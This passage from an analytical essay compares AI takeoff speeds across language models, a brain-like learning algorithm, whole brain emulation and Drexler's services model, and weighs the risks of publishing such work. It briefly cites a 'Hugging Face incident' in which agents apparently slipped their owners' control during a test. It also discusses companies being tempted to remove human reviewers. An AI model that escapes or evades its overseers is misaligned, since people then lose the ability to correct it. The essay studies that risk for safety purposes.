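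The mistake about compute is the most instructive for judging architectures. In 2008 Yudkowsky estimated that a mind about as capable as a human's could probably run on a desktop computer of the time, and perhaps on one from 1996. A 2008 desktop performed very roughly 10^11 operations a second, so by his estimate the company with 10^21 operations a second could run ten billion copies of such a mind. A takeoff forecast based on that estimate would have predicted a huge overhang from the first day. In practice, even comparatively frugal AI startups came to need computers that would have been the most powerful in the world in 2008.

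Language models show only how a path that needs a lot of hardware develops, so Yudkowsky could still be right that a path needing much less is possible. He has attributed the heavy use of compute to the limits of the researchers, not to any basic fact about computer science. If he is right, language models are far from the limits of efficiency, and the hardware that companies have bought to run them is an overhang for whoever finds a better algorithm.

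The record partly supports Hanson and Christiano on the size of jumps. Each generation of language models had a weaker predecessor that people used and paid for, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has described GPT-4 as better than GPT-3 in a hundred little ways. But the transformer was a single, fairly simple idea that changed the whole field. Christiano also expected weaker systems to transform the economy first, which has not happened so far. World output has stayed close to its trend, as Yudkowsky said it would.

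### A wager on the Mathematical Olympiad

Christiano and Yudkowsky found it hard to agree on a bet, because their forecasts differ most about the last years before superintelligence. They settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. According to Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), he gave less than an 8 percent chance that an AI built before the contest could win a gold medal in any year from 2022 to 2025, and Yudkowsky gave more than 16 percent.

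They also agreed on roughly how much the result should count. Yudkowsky gave an AI winning gold twice the probability that Christiano did, so if one won, someone who had trusted them equally should trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano. If no AI won, that person should trust Christiano only about 1.1 times as much as Yudkowsky, because Christiano gave that outcome a probability of 92 percent and Yudkowsky gave it 84 percent.

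*Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* reports that both OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal level at the International Math Olympiad in July 2025. According to *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, OpenAI's model worked under the contestants' rules, in two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or internet, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. In *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, Willison quotes the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei as saying that the result did not come from narrow methods designed for the task.

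The exact terms of the wager remained somewhat unclear, because Yudkowsky and Christiano had at first spoken loosely of what AI could do by the end of 2025. In a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano said he would prefer to settle the wager by whether an AI built before the contest could win gold. One commenter thought OpenAI's announcement did not yet meet the wager's formal standards but came close to a win for Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky was right in substance, and Christiano had underestimated how fast AI would improve at mathematics.

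This is modest evidence about takeoff. Christiano wrote that neither he nor Yudkowsky had thought very carefully about the question, and that it would be reasonable not to change one's mind much. Someone else remarked that most people in deep learning would have taken Yudkowsky's side anyway, so his forecast was hardly a bold prediction from his theory.

The wager was also about how soon an ability would arrive, not whether it would arrive in a jump. Weaker versions did come first. Before any system reached gold, one that combined a language model with symbolic reasoning solved 27 of 30 Olympiad geometry problems, slightly more than the 25.9 a human gold medallist typically solves. Christiano had said in advance that a bronze or silver medal would not surprise him. In 2026, about a year after the gold medals, AI solved the Millennium Prize problem that Patel wrote about. This looks like the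 stepwise progress Christiano expects, but with very little time between steps.

### Designs that nobody has built

Fermi understood neutrons and uranium well enough to calculate beforehand that his pile would become critical between the 56th and 57th layers of bricks. Yudkowsky does not think anyone understands thinking machines nearly as well, and hopes only to answer coarser questions, such as whether an AI that improves itself would speed up at all. A ranking of research paths by takeoff speed is also fairly coarse, so it may be possible even though exact forecasts are not.

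A coarse estimate can still rank two systems if its errors are small compared with the gap between them. If the estimates of 10^15 and 10^19 operations a second could each be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the lighter system would still run at least a hundred times as many copies on the same hardware. But if each could be wrong by a factor of a thousand, the system ranked as lighter might need a hundred times as much compute as the other, and the ranking would be worthless. Yudkowsky's desktop shows that errors of a thousandfold or more do happen, even to people who have thought about the subject for years.

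The estimates are most reliable where people can test a prototype or where physics and manufacturing capacity set a limit. If a design needs chips that nobody yet makes, its developer will not have a million copies in the first week. Estimates of generation time are moderately good for similar reasons. But nobody has a reliable way to count the insights that remain. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this for years without agreeing, and the success of language models hasn't settled the question.

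A design can also change while people are building it. Someone judging language models in 2020 would have looked at pretraining and concluded that each turn of the loop had to take months. Developers can now also improve a model after pretraining, so some turns are shorter. Developers will usually try to remove whatever slows them down, so a slow feature is stronger evidence of a slow takeoff if it would be hard to engineer away. For example, a shortage of special chips might last a few years, but a good engineer may soon speed up a slow training program.

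Wrongly labeling a path slow is a worse mistake than wrongly labeling it fast, because people may plan for years of testing and get weeks, rather than pass over a good option. So when the estimates are close, it is safer to treat the paths as tied, choose on other grounds, and compare their speeds again once there are prototypes. A ranking deserves some confidence when one path is slower on nearly every feature and stays slower across the whole range of plausible values. That will be hardest to establish for a path like Byrnes's, which depends on a learning algorithm that nobody has found yet.

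## Would a brain-like learning algorithm take off faster?

A large language model does most of its learning before anyone uses it. Training adjusts its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, until it predicts human text well. After that, the weights normally stay fixed. If a user explains something new, the model can use the explanation only while it remains in the context window, the limited text the model reads each time it answers. People keep learning as they work, so someone who packs groceries for a month gets better at it without having to relearn everything else.

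A brain-like learning algorithm would learn continually from experience, as people do. Its developers would need to find out how the brain learns, but they would not have to copy what any particular brain has learned. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) hopes that nobody finds this algorithm until people know much more about making it safe. He expects it to reach superintelligence within two years of first doing anything impressive, and possibly within a week.

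### From one brain design to superintelligence

Byrnes starts from the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. He regards it as a single, fairly uniform learning algorithm that starts out random and consists of about 100 million repeating units. Like Yudkowsky, he infers from the size of the genome that the brain's design can't be very long. Yet people with this design invented farming, science and rockets, none of which anyone needed on the savannah. He concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack and nobody has discovered.

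A person steering an unfamiliar robot by remote control improves within hours, without needing a new kind of brain. Byrnes expects a brain-like AI to learn robotics or industrial design in the same way, so neither humans nor AIs would have to do a separate research project for each field.

He also expects it to need very little compute. He guesses that one consumer gaming card could run a system that thinks at human level and speed, and could even train it from scratch. He puts the training at 2 × 10^22 operations, about a thousandth of what GPT-4 took. In practice, he thinks developers would use ten or more data-centre chips and finish training in a couple of weeks. These guesses are at least consistent, since ten chips each performing 10^15 operations a second would complete about 1.2 × 10^22 in two weeks.

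The most unusual step in Byrnes's argument is the claim that most of the difficult research would come before a brain-like system impressed anyone. Language models became useful early because they imitate vast amounts of human writing, a shortcut that a brain-like system would not have. Byrnes compares it to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go and chess by playing against itself, starting from random moves. Language models also set a high standard, because a new kind of AI will attract little money or attention until it can do something they can't. He thinks any obstacle to superintelligence would already have stopped the system from getting that far.

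Byrnes estimates that getting from the first impressive result to superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of research. He says the same step takes millions of person-years in the AI 2027 scenario. At the low end of his range, the training run that produces the first impressive result would also go on to reach superintelligence.

This takeoff would not require recursive self-improvement. In terms of Bostrom's fraction, people who expect a fast takeoff from language models think improvement will get much harder but AI will add more than enough effort to compensate. Byrnes thinks improvement will be easy for a while, because developers could give the system more neurons, run it faster, make it more curious, or copy it and merge what the copies learn. AIs doing research might then shorten the takeoff a little more.

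If he is right, companies would probably never sell the weak versions, and superintelligence would arrive in a world much like today's. If each correction took six months, developers could make four in sequence at the slow end of his range and none at the fast end. They would also have had hardly any time with systems that resembled the dangerous one.

### Why language models might not get there first

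None of this matters much if language models reach superintelligence first, but Byrnes does not expect them ever to do so. In the discussion of *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (Byrnes, 2026), he imagines removing all linear algebra from a model's training data and then putting several linear algebra textbooks in its context window. Nobody has done this experiment, but he predicts that the model could not solve difficult problems that went beyond the books. This is because understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrices, and the model would have to work through all these ideas again for each word it wrote, in a fixed number of steps. A student would spend weeks learning the material, which would change the connections in her brain, and would then find the same page easy.

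One commenter replied that a model can write explanations for itself and build on them, and that reinforcement learning could train it to write the kind that helps it most. Byrnes answered that such notes only add more textbook material. The commenter also doubted that automating AI research requires a whole new field of concepts, since models' knowledge already includes a great deal of statistics and machine learning. This second objection seems more important for takeoff, because AI could speed up research a lot without inventing anything like linear algebra.

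A developer could also train a model on its own conclusions. In the comments on *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* (2026), Byrnes predicts that this would eventually make the model worse, because some conclusions would be wrong and training would build them into the weights, leading to further mistakes. Another commenter suggested having AI agents run experiments and consult people before they train on the results. This should work best where conclusions are easy to check, as they are for many changes to a training method.

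In the early 2026 interview, Byrnes admits that he would probably have been surprised by how much language models can now do. He no longer says that they will plateau, since they can keep improving at many things while remaining worse than people at building new concepts on other new concepts. This position is more defensible but harder to test, and it leaves room for language models to transform the world before his algorithm exists.

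### Compute, learning and experiments

The brain is the best available evidence for how much compute a copy of it would need. For *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and compared several ways to estimate this amount. The method he trusts most counts signals between neurons. The brain has between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses, the connections that carry these signals, and each passes on roughly 0.1 to 1 signals a second, for a total of 10^13 to 10^15 signals a second. Allowing 1 to 100 operations per signal gives 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second, which he thinks probably covers learning as well.

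Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 operations a second is more likely than not enough to do what the brain does, and gives less than a 10 percent chance that it takes more than 10^21. Other methods give different estimates, such as 10^16 to 10^20 from scaling up artificial networks that imitate the retina. *Comments on the singularity is nowhere near*, also by Byrnes, discusses the researcher Tim Dettmers's estimate of 10^21, which Dettmers himself considers too low.

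A company with hardware that performs 10^21 operations a second could therefore run very different numbers of copies:

| Estimate | Operations per second for one copy | Copies |
|---|---|---|
| Low end of Carlsmith's main range | 10^13 | 100 million |
| Byrnes's single gaming card | roughly 10^14 | 10 million |
| Carlsmith's "more likely than not" figure | 10^15 | 1 million |
| High end of Carlsmith's main range | 10^17 | 10,000 |
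| Dettmers | 10^21 | 1 |

Carlsmith estimates how much computing power would be enough, given the right software. He compares his method to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many bricks are enough but not whether a better design could use fewer. His figures also leave out memory. If each synapse took one byte, a copy would need at least 100 terabytes, thousands of times as much as a gaming card holds, so Byrnes's guess requires an algorithm that stores much less. A comment on *Brain efficiency* suggests that about a thousand agents running on a thousand chips could share one brain-sized network in memory. But copies that had learned different things could not share the whole network.

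Learning on the job would shorten some cycles of the feedback loop. A copy that found a better way to design experiments on Monday could use it on Tuesday, and so could the other copies if developers had a way to merge what the copies learned. A language model can store a discovery as text, but the discovery enters its weights only after more training. A better learning algorithm might still require training a new system from scratch. If that took two weeks, a developer could do it 26 times a year, compared with four times for a model that takes three months to train.

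However, continual learning doesn't by itself make progress accelerate. People learn throughout their careers without becoming twice as capable every year. How much a system gains from experience depends on what it has left to learn, which can't be measured for a brain-like algorithm until one exists.

It would also make faults harder to correct. Byrnes points out that a system might not understand something during testing and then figure it out later. Developers would have to keep testing the system after release, and further learning might undo a fix.

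If training took little compute, it would largely remove the shortage of compute for experiments, which is one of the main reasons to doubt an intelligence explosion from language models. If each full training run needed only ten chips, a company could do 10,000 runs at once on 100,000 suitable chips it already owned. Byrnes expects the algorithm to run on ordinary hardware, which would make the hardware overhang very large from the first day, with enough chips worldwide to run hundreds of millions of copies.

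It is less clear how far the first brain-like system would be from the limits of efficiency. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) argues that AI developers usually get close to the limits of a given method quickly. Byrnes thinks that, apart from the invention of the transformer, the core learning algorithm of language models has improved less than tenfold in efficiency since 2018, or about 30 percent a year. Published estimates of software progress are much higher, but he attributes most of the difference to better data, adjustments to new hardware, and the way analysts measure progress.

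One of Byrnes's examples is nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, while training nanochat costs $73. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware might account for a factor of 6 in this 600-fold drop, better data for 8, better learning algorithms for 5, and other optimisations for 2.5. He doesn't expect brain-like AI to depend on training data in the same way, so one source of slow, steady gains would be missing. He warns that he has no experience of training language models and that the analogy is not strong evidence.

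If Byrnes is right about the limits, takeoff on this path would differ from a software intelligence explosion. Efficiency might rise very quickly and then level off, after which growth would depend mainly on how many chips developers could use. The leveling off would do little to help anyone trying to correct a fault during the initial rise.

### Would the early versions go unnoticed?

The most detailed reply to *Foom & Doom 1* is a comment by Ryan Greenblatt. Much like Christiano, he expects a weaker version of any new kind of AI to come first. It might need a thousand times as much compute as the brain but already do some things better than people. Large companies could run it on their existing clusters. Greenblatt expects such a system to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU.

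He also doesn't accept that an algorithm with a simple core would take little work to develop. The essentials of today's language models would fit in a 30-page guide, but developing them took many years of research. He thinks developers could make a brain-like algorithm useful sooner by combining it with a language model or training it on far more human examples than any person sees.

Byrnes expects this kind of imitation to get in the way. When people hear something they don't understand, they usually ask about it, whereas a language model learns to repeat it. He also argues that a gradual takeoff requires a bottleneck that allows impressive results but then blocks superintelligence for hundreds of person-years of research, and he can't think of one. Once researchers understand the brain in outline, he expects them to find the missing details in about 100,000 existing neuroscience papers.

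Another commenter argues that because natural selection keeps changes that are useful when they appear, the brain might contain twenty separate innovations, and an AI with only some of them might be weak or very expensive to run. Someone else replies that researchers may not find the parts in the order that evolution did. A person who copies a modern steam engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. Both are possible, and looking at the finished brain can't rule out either.

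Greenblatt's bottleneck is the time it takes to make the algorithm as efficient as the brain. Whether this would slow takeoff depends on how much compute the first good version needs. From AlphaZero's record at Go, he estimates that going from the level of a skilled human player to far beyond the best takes 30 to 300 times as much compute. If the skilled version needed ten chips, the superhuman one would need 300 to 3,000, which many companies have. He expects AI in general to improve more slowly with added compute. At that rate, the same improvement would take nearly 40,000 times as much, but the largest companies could still supply the 400,000 chips. If the first skilled version needed 100,000 chips, however, even a 30-fold increase would require 3 million, and the builders would probably need better algorithms or new data centres first.

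Byrnes's case is weakest on the cost of running the first brain-like system. Carlsmith's work makes it plausible that a finished system would be cheap to run, but it doesn't show that the first one would be. Early versions of a technology are often inefficient, and companies can now afford to run inefficient systems. They would have good reason to run this one if it did something language models could not.

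### What one brain can do without a culture

The argument from the brain may also give the brain too much credit. No one person invented rockets; people drew on knowledge built up and taught over thousands of years, which supports Hanson's view that a mind needs a large stock of content. A commenter on the Byrnes interview argues that language models could also accumulate knowledge this way, with a million copies of one model gathering experience to train the next. Another commenter, on *Foom & Doom 1*, suggests that even an AI that doesn't imitate people may slow down around human level because it would run out of people to learn from.

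Byrnes answers that a superintelligence would not have to know everything at the start. If someone asked it about cryptocurrency and it knew nothing about it, its copies could spend a day reading and experimenting, which at their speed would amount to months or years of study. He also points out that children in Nicaragua who had no language to learn created their own sign language.

The need for culture is less of an obstacle to AI than it was to our ancestors, because so much of human culture is already in writing. An AI that reads quickly could reach the edge of human knowledge in many subjects without repeating the history that produced it. Going further would require new discoveries, some of which depend on slow physical experiments. But a million copies that can exchange what they learn would have some of the advantages of a culture. The need for culture therefore makes a very small,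 isolated superintelligence less likely, but it doesn't rule out a fast takeoff.

### If existing AI finds the algorithm

Language models might also find the algorithm themselves. Byrnes doubted this in 2025 and compared them to other research tools, such as a search engine or a programming library. That comparison is harder to defend now that METR has found that AI has helped to double Anthropic's pace. In the same essay, he used the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, as an example of something that might stay unsolved however much money people spent on it. It was proved with the help of AI in November 2026. The proof makes it risky to assume that AI can't invent a new way of learning, though it doesn't show that AI can.

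He also answers that he is mainly concerned with what happens after the discovery, whoever makes it. This is reasonable, because a discovery by AI would hardly slow the takeoff. The algorithm would probably start out in a company that already had huge data centres and many automated researchers.

Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* predicts that companies will quickly adopt a new method if language models stop improving. Most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up, which companies have already done. The post also predicts that, after a few months of confusion, progress would continue from where language models stopped, at about the same rate. The argument for quick adoption is convincing, but the claim about the rate is less convincing, because if the new algorithm needed a thousandth of the compute, companies that used all their compute on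 it might see a large jump.

Developers may also get much of the benefit of continual learning without a new algorithm. *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that better memory and longer contexts can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* suggests that methods for updating weights may be closer than people assume. In either case, the two research paths would partly merge. Takeoff from language models would speed up, but people would at least have experience with earlier models.

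### Who is working on continual learning

Several groups were working on continual learning or on alternatives to language models in 2026:

- Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continually from their own experience. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* reports that Sutton thinks language models represent about a quarter of intelligence. He considers catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones, completely curable.
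- A team at the University of Alberta proposed a mathematical framework called FAME for continual reinforcement learning, according to Leiphone's *强化学习大本营新作* (2026).
- Ying Wang, Yann LeCun and two colleagues at New York University developed a world model, a system that predicts how its surroundings will behave, that can adjust to surprises while it plans. NYU CDS's *Ying Wang introduces world model that keeps learning after training* (2026) gives the example of a robot picking up an object that weighs less than it expected.
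- Sakana, an AI company, trained a network that converts a document directly into a small update to a language model's weights. Byrnes does not count this as continual learning in his sense.
- Induction Labs trained a model on experience that it found for itself. It beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a benchmark of computer-terminal tasks that the developers had kept out of training, as IBTimes UK's *David Li's AI Experiment Let the Model Choose What to Explore* (2026) reports.

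The Induction Labs result is the most relevant to takeoff speed, because it suggests that a model can find useful training data without people supplying it. If that worked widely, a shortage of human data would slow progress less. But the result comes from one benchmark of terminal tasks, which are easy to check. None of these projects has shown general human-level ability at low compute, or a short gap between a first success and superhuman performance. A useful test would be to measure how much more compute and research a continually learning system needs, once it first becomes competent at some broad kind of work, to surpass the best people at it.

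### Whether to publish

If a few pages of code could start a takeoff, publishing them might be extremely dangerous. Byrnes thinks that progress towards brain-like AI depends mainly on researchers who experiment with small models and post their papers and code online. He expects that once the method was known, tens of thousands of people and organisations could train a superintelligence. Monitoring the world's largest data centres would then do little to prevent this.

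He has almost no hope of regulating this research. The United States once restricted exports of an algorithm, but the algorithm spread anyway and the restrictions turned out to be unconstitutional. He also worries about campaigns against language models, because researchers who want to replace them with something more powerful can present their work as the safer alternative. Some already describe it as more controllable or robust, and he believes they are sincere.

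Secrecy would have its own risks. A group that kept the algorithm to itself and was far ahead could use its lead to test each step, though Byrnes thinks this would gain months at best. But outsiders could not assess the danger or help with alignment, and nobody could easily stop the group from misusing its power. If the algorithm leaked, the group would lose its lead and everyone else would have had no time to prepare.

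Greenblatt's view gives more reason to publish, at least early on. If the first versions are weak and need a large cluster, few people could misuse them, and publication would let many others study their faults. A researcher can't be sure beforehand which view is right, but withholding a result is easier to reverse than publishing it. This favours holding back the code and details of any method that suddenly learns far more from the same compute, and showing them first to outside safety researchers.

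This argument is compatible with publishing some research on the brain. Byrnes himself has spent years studying how the brain produces social instincts such as kindness, hoping to give future AI better motives, and he publishes that work. Such research could help people control a brain-like system without revealing how to build one, although the two kinds of knowledge will not always be easy to separate.

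Delay would leave more time for this work. It would also add to the hardware overhang. But if Byrnes is right about compute, then there is already enough hardware for a very fast takeoff, and waiting would make that problem only somewhat worse.

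## Would brain emulation or a system of separate AI services take off more slowly?

Byrnes's path depends on somebody working out how the brain learns. Whole brain emulation would avoid that problem by copying one person's brain into software, neuron by neuron, and running the copy. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap for doing this, argues that it requires little understanding of the brain as a whole. Engineers would need a complete list of the brain's parts and the rules by which each part changes from moment to moment, but they wouldn't need to know why the result was intelligent.

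One reason to hope for a slow takeoff from brain emulation is that people could emulate a brain without understanding how it works, and would then find it hard to improve. The emulation would start out about as clever as the person who was scanned, and no better at redesigning her brain than she was. But people could run a million copies of it without redesigning anything, so the speed of takeoff depends largely on how much hardware is available when the first emulation works.

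### Which technology is ready last

Brain emulation needs three technologies. The first is scanning, which means preserving a brain, slicing it and imaging the slices finely enough to see the connections between neurons. The second is modelling, which turns the images into working software and requires equations for how each kind of neuron behaves. The third is computers with enough memory and speed to run the model.

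If computing power is the last requirement for emulation to be met, the first emulations will be few and slow, as Shulman and Sandberg expected of any human-level AI limited by hardware. They may even run slower than human thought. People would also see emulated animals before emulated humans. A person has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse, so if the price of computing halves every two years, a mouse emulation becomes affordable about twenty years before a human one.

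If scanning is the last technology to mature, computers will already be more powerful than emulation requires, and the first successful scan can become thousands of workers at once, perhaps all copies of a few people. The greatest surprise would come if modelling is last. Laboratories might store scans for years with little result, until somebody finds the missing rules and every stored scan becomes usable. This is a hardware overhang like the one a new learning algorithm could exploit. Funding is also less likely to produce a modelling breakthrough on schedule because, as Sandberg and Bostrom point out, extra money can buy more microscopes or computers fairly easily, but neuroscientific understanding responds less to investment.

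In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) simulated 100,000 possible histories. Each history used randomly drawn values for the level of detail an emulation needs, a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion, the future price of computing, and the dates when scanning and neuroscience would succeed. Sandberg ran the model with two sets of historical computer prices.

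| Last technology | Share of histories, 2006 price data | Share of histories, 2001 price data | Emulations that $1 million can run at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | 56% | 32% | 0.001 to 1 |
| Scanning | 8% | 17% | Often under 1,000, sometimes billions |
| Modelling | 35% | 51% | Often under 1,000, sometimes billions |

Changing the price data changed which technology most often came last, so the model can't settle the question. Sandberg says that in many ways it only combines his own guesses. Its more useful result is the last column, which shows how different the first year of emulation could be. Hanson objected in *Computing cost floor soon* that an earlier version made the cost of computing fall to a fixed floor by about 2040. If computing keeps getting cheaper after that, even more spare hardware would be available when a late breakthrough in modelling came.

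Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, conclude that emulation is probably safer if it comes sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. They also suggest, less confidently, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, since more emulations would then exist at the start. This is odd advice if takeoff speed is the only criterion, because it makes modelling the last step. It makes more sense as protection against concentrated power, if the emulations came from many different people.

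Eckersley and Sandberg's other concern is computer security. They think publishing the technology would make it safer if owners can keep control of their processors, because anyone who wants more emulations would have to pay for the hardware. If processing time is easy to steal, emulations could multiply on other people's machines, and openness might be more dangerous. They tentatively favoured openness in 2014, but the Hugging Face incident makes it harder to be confident that owners will stay in control.

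### How far emulation has come

Computing power no longer looks like the obvious candidate for the last requirement for brain emulation to be met. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China used 14,000 graphics chips to simulate 86 billion simplified neurons, as many as a human brain has. Schons explains in *Building Brains on a Computer* that this was not an emulation, because the researchers had to guess the wiring from a brain scan a million times too coarse to show it and gave each neuron only a fifth to a tenth of its real number of connections. The simulation ran at a 120th of natural speed and covered five minutes of brain time.

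The data needed for a real emulation are much further away. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reports that the cost of mapping a neuron and its connections has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm to roughly $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. It would have to fall to one cent for a map of a human brain to cost about a billion dollars. Nobody has yet recorded more than 90 percent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once, and the best recordings of a worm with about 300 neurons capture half of them.

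Brain emulation is most advanced in fruit flies. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) describes a model by the company Eon Systems in which 139,255 simulated neurons make a simulated body walk and groom itself, but can't form memories. In September 2026, Google and the research institute HHMI Janelia released a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, and enthusiasts soon used it to play video games. Mineault (2026) replies in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that nobody has uploaded a fly. The creator of one demonstration admitted that it had learned only one music track and made little use of what the fly "saw". The map shows how many connections link two neurons, but not the connections' exact strength or delays, or the neurons' electrical properties.

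An emulation's inability to learn matters most for takeoff. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 forum memo, notes that most demonstrations keep the connections between neurons fixed. Such an emulation might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it would be of little use as a researcher because it couldn't remember an experiment from earlier that day. Scientists would have to observe the same synapses repeatedly to find out how connections change over days, but the methods that show synapses in enough detail destroy the tissue.

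Schons guesses that the first human emulation could arrive by the late 2040s, but says it could easily take 20 to 50 years longer. If somebody produced one tomorrow, each copy would need 10,000 to 40,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, cost about $40,000 an hour and run at most five times as fast as a person, according to the memo, which used an AI model for many of its calculations. A company with hardware for 10^21 operations a second has roughly a million such chips, so it could run only 25 to 100 emulations, and takeoff would be very slow.

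If computing prices halved every two years for another twenty years, the same copy would cost about $40 an hour, less than many skilled workers, and the same budget would run a thousand times as many copies. Engineers might also make the software much more efficient. The memo's estimate of the processing needed is 300 to 1,000 times Carlsmith's figure of 10^15 operations a second. Memory is the tighter limit now, but removing connections that contribute little would reduce the memory needed too. If Schons is right about the date, scanning or modelling is therefore likely to be the last part of emulation to be ready, which would make takeoff fast.

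Running more copies of an emulated brain would probably be easier than running each copy faster. The chips running one brain have to exchange signals for every tenth of a millisecond of simulated time, and at high speeds they would spend most of their time waiting for those signals. Better networks would help, but delays between chips tend to shrink more slowly than computing prices.

### An economy of copies

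In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson uses standard economics to describe what might happen if emulations arrive before any other human-level AI. An employer who needs another engineer can copy one for the price of the hardware, so wages fall towards that price and the workforce grows as fast as factories can build computers. Most emulations are copies of a few hundred unusually productive people. A typical one thinks about a thousand times as fast as its original, and the economy doubles every month or so.

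Hanson's emulation scenario is an example of a takeoff that is fast but not concentrated. It is extremely fast by Christiano's test, although no emulation is much smarter than a smart human. Hanson doesn't expect one project to take over the world, because growth depends on many firms supplying one another.

He expects this period to last only a year or two of calendar time. An emulation running a thousand times as fast as a person would experience that as one or two thousand years, so emulations could do a great deal of safety research. Running emulations faster would speed up both capability research and much of the work of correction. But at the memo's limit of five times human speed, they would get only ten years of experience in two calendar years. People outside would have two years in either case.

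### Neuromorphic AI and a second takeoff

In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (The Conversation, 2014), Bostrom predicts that emulation research would probably lead first to neuromorphic AI, which borrows some of the brain's methods without copying any particular brain. Researchers who worked out how a piece of cortex learns could use the discovery without scanning a whole brain. Eth explains that Bostrom considers neuromorphic AI the least safe of the three paths, partly because it would be messier than AI built from scratch. It would also lack the human values that a faithful emulation might inherit.

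Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought that the messiness of brain-inspired AI might at least slow self-improvement. Whether it would depends on what researchers borrow from the brain. Brain circuits that nobody understands could be hard to improve, but a compact learning rule might cause the very fast takeoff that Byrnes fears.

In Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety*, however, Anders Sandberg and the neuroscientist Randal Koene concluded that emulation might not help AI research much, because copying a brain doesn't require understanding its algorithms. The roadmap makes the same argument, which would be stronger if modelling neurons were easy. Researchers can't yet infer what a neuron does from a picture of it, so they have to study how neurons compute and learn, and that knowledge is the most likely to help AI research. Mapping connections alone seems less risky. A reply to *A case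 that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that some mapping projects are worthwhile and that people should judge each by what it would enable.

Even a successful emulation might only postpone an AI takeoff. Emulated computer scientists would presumably work on AI, and eventually they would build something smarter than themselves. Salamon, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, says that emulation is not a stable end point, though it may help people build safe AI. According to *Superintelligence 27*, another part of the reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, Bostrom thinks this second transition should be less explosive than an AI takeoff in today's world. The emulations would already be numerous and fast, so a new AI would have less of an advantage over them, and they might find it easier to control.

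If emulation came first, the world would still have to survive a later transition to AI. Suppose that going straight to AI carries a 20 percent risk of catastrophe, and that emulation carries a 5 percent risk but reduces the later risk from AI to 15 percent. The total risk with emulation first would still be about 19 percent. Bostrom concludes that emulation probably lowers the risk of the first transition, but that its effect on the combined risk of both is unclear.

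He is also unsure that emulation would take off slowly. The guide expresses more doubt than he does, because an almost complete emulation may be worth very little, which is an unusual reason to expect abrupt progress. The memo suggests that an emulation with slightly wrong rules for learning could be in effect drunk or insane. Christiano's argument that companies will sell a slightly worse version first applies poorly to such a product.

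Such a fault would also take a long time to correct. If it appeared only after a year of experience, testing a fix at five times human speed would take ten weeks. If the scan had missed an important molecule, the project would need another brain, since scanning destroys the original. Faithful emulations would have human faults, which people know how to watch for, but that knowledge would become less useful as soon as someone began to modify the emulations. Emulation's potential advantage is therefore a slower takeoff, and only if computing is the last technology to be ready.

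Brain emulation will probably not arrive before other advanced AI. The memo estimates that even with superintelligent help, a human emulation would take at least six months and more likely over a year, because neurons have to mature in the laboratory and someone has to prepare and image the tissue. Unless people stop developing other AI, the takeoff that emulation was supposed to replace would already be under way.

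### Research divided among many services

Eric Drexler's proposal is much closer to existing technology. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argued that people should expect advanced AI to be a growing collection of services, rather than a single agent that pursues its own goals and improves itself. Each service would perform a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a chip, with limited time and resources. Because developing new services is also a service, the collection could eventually do anything that a general system could.

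Separate systems can divide up AI research in the same way. One system proposes a change to a training method, another writes the code, a third runs the experiment and a fourth checks for mistakes. People decide which results to use, and the improved tools help with the next round. This is still recursive self-improvement in Ord's broad sense, although no system rewrites itself or needs information about what the others are doing.

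Dividing AI into separate services does not in itself make takeoff slow. Jones's equation uses the amount of research labour, so the result is the same whether that labour comes from one kind of general system or from ten thousand specialised ones. Drexler himself argued that human oversight need not slow rapid improvement. He thought basic research on algorithms could proceed with little supervision while people concentrated on what AI systems were allowed to do in the world. The Hugging Face incident makes that division less reassuring, because it happened during a test, before anyone had given the agents a job outside the company.

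People would slow the takeoff only if each round of research had to wait for them. If a round takes 90 days and people then spend three days reviewing it, the review reduces the pace by about 3 percent. If automation shortens the research to three days, the same review cuts the pace in half. Human review therefore slows research by a larger proportion as progress accelerates, and a company closely matched with its competitors would be tempted to remove the reviewers when their judgment mattered most.

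The case for services is much stronger on correction time. A bounded task has a specification, so testers can recognise a failure, and engineers can trace it to one component. They can replace a faulty chip-design service without retraining the translation service. They can also give the same job to two services built differently and investigate when the answers differ.

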